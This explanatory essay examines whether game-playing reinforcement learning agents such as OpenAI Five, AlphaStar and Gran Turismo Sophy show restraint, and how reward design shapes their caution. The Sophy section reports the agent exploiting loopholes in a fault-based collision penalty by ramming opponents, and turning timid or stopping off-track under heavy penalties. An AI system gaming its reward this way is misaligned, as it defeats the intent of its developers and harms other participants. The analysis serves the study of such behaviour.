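The reward didn't count some other losses. A hero kept the points for gold after spending it, and lost none when one of its team's soldiers died. A hero even earned 0.15 points for a "deny", which means killing a soldier on its own side so that the enemy can't collect the gold for it.

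The agent did not hold back on spending either. It bought its heroes back early and used potions and slow-recharging spells more readily than people do. This may well have been good play, but we would expect an agent that avoided uncounted losses to do the opposite. Harming the enemy increased its reward.

AlphaStar took great trouble to save wounded soldiers and workers, which helped it win because surviving units can fight or mine again. So although its reward ignored lost units, saving them doesn't show that it held back more than winning required. When losing units was more useful, training produced agents that sacrificed them on purpose, as in the strategy that gave up two Oracles.

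A better test would give AlphaStar two equally certain ways to win, one of which would lose more of its own units. If it consistently chose the way that lost fewer units, the result of the game would not explain that choice. The experimenter would still have to rule out imitation of human players, who may save their units out of habit.

### Penalties for collisions in Gran Turismo Sophy

Developers who want an agent to avoid a certain harm can penalize that harm in the reward. Sony AI did this with Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that races cars in a PlayStation game. In October 2021, Sophy beat a team of four of the world's best players by 104 points to 52.

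*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a racing agent that seemed to hold back even before its developers had settled how to penalise collisions. Rewarding progress around the track did not give the agent enough reason to win, so behind a fast opponent it learned to follow and collect its points without risking a serious crash. It began to overtake when the developers added a reward for gaining ground on other cars, which showed that its earlier caution came from the reward. Nobody has published a similar experiment on OpenAI Five or AlphaStar.

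Racing also has rules of good conduct, which human judges called stewards apply after looking at each incident. The agent received a signal when cars touched, but not whose fault it was. MacAlpine, MacGlashan and Devlic (2022), in *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship*, describe how hard it was to turn these rules into points:

- When the developers penalised every collision, the agent sometimes braked too early or gave way to opponents.
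- With very large penalties, it pulled off to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove on alone.
- When they penalised only collisions that seemed to be its fault, it found loopholes. Just over a week before its first public event, in July 2021, it was crashing into opponents to push them out of the way.

The final reward combined a small penalty for any contact with larger ones for clear misconduct. The penalty for hitting a car from behind grew with the square of the difference in speed. The agent still received two penalties for excessive contact in the October race on the Sarthe track, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

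Wurman and colleagues later trained versions without some of the collision penalties and raced them against copies of the October agent. These versions were more aggressive, and the stewards and test drivers judged them much too unsporting. Sophy's good conduct therefore depended on the penalties. It was not restraint by the strict definition, because causing harm lowered Sophy's reward.

### What the two games leave out

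Wurman and colleagues point out that in racing, one driver's mistake can cause another driver to be penalised, which does not happen in zero-sum games such as Go and chess. Dota and StarCraft are also zero-sum: one side's win is the other's loss, so the two sides have no common interest that an agent could protect by holding back. There are no bystanders either. Dota has creatures that belong to neither team, but players kill them for gold.

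Losses are also reversible, because each new game starts from the beginning. A disastrous gamble could lose either agent at most one of the enormous number of games it played, so training could not teach the agents to treat an irreversible loss differently from an ordinary defeat.

No study of either agent measured restraint directly. The apparent cases of restraint all have ordinary explanations, but that is only weak evidence about how such agents would behave where restraint mattered more.

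### Does skill make an agent careful?

The evidence suggests that agents become better at judging risks as they become more capable. It gives less support to the broader claim that they become more careful, although the change in OpenAI Five's style could be read that way.

OpenAI Five sometimes attacked with badly hurt heroes, which a generally cautious agent would have pulled back. Better training led it to attack less in group fights, where its early play had been too bold, and to attack Roshan more than its predecessors, whose play had been too timid.

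DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* describes a similar mixture. In one game, AlphaGo made an exchange that was certain to strengthen its opponent but had only an uncertain benefit for itself. Go players usually avoid such exchanges, and DeepMind credited the move to "a keen sense of risk and reward". In another game, AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line from the edge, which players traditionally regard as a losing approach, and then gained a winning advantage. DeepMind chose these examples to illustrate new ideas, so they don't show how often AlphaGo took risks.

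Gran Turismo Sophy provides the best evidence against the idea that skill brings general caution. Suppose that passing another car is worth g points, that a collision costs c points, and that the chance of a collision is p. Ignoring other costs of a crash, passing is worthwhile when

$$p < \frac{g}{c}$$

If g is 1 and c is 5, the agent should pass whenever the chance of a collision is below 20%. A clumsy driver with a 30% chance of colliding should stay back, while a skilled one with a 10% chance should pass. If c is 100, the limit falls to 1% and both should stay back, and if there is no penalty, both should pass.

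This model matches much of what Sony AI saw. MacAlpine and colleagues report that a penalty for any collision made an early agent timid, but a later agent raced confidently despite such a penalty because it drove better around other cars. They also credit a better choice of training opponents. Agents that trained against aggressive drivers learned that being near another car usually led to a collision, so they kept away from opponents and became less competitive.

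Sophy also lacked some patience that would have helped it win. It tried hard to pass opponents who were about to slow down for a penalty, when a human driver might have waited and passed them easily. On straights it took the first chance to pass, sometimes leaving the other car enough room to pass it back. Wurman and colleagues, who cite both OpenAI Five and AlphaStar as milestones, treat etiquette and strategy as separate abilities from controlling the car, so an agent can be superhuman at one and poor at another.

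Later work on Sophy also suggests that developers can adjust caution separately from skill. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) calls sportsmanship the project's hardest problem and reports that the developers trained the version released in March 2025 to show more of it. It also describes Residual-MPPI, a method that can make the agent drive more conservatively without retraining its network. The method needs as few as 100 laps of data, while an alternative needs 80,000.

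Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind has published a measurement of how risk-taking changed as its agents became more skilled. OpenAI kept 83 reference versions for rating its agents, ranging from random play to the version that beat OG. It could have put each version in the same saved positions against the same opponents, and recorded how often it attacked and whether the attack improved its chance of winning. If skill brings general caution, the stronger versions should attack less often even when attacking helps, whereas if it brings better judgement, they should attack more often when it helps and less often when it doesn't. DeepMind could have run the same test with the almost 900 players in AlphaStar's league.
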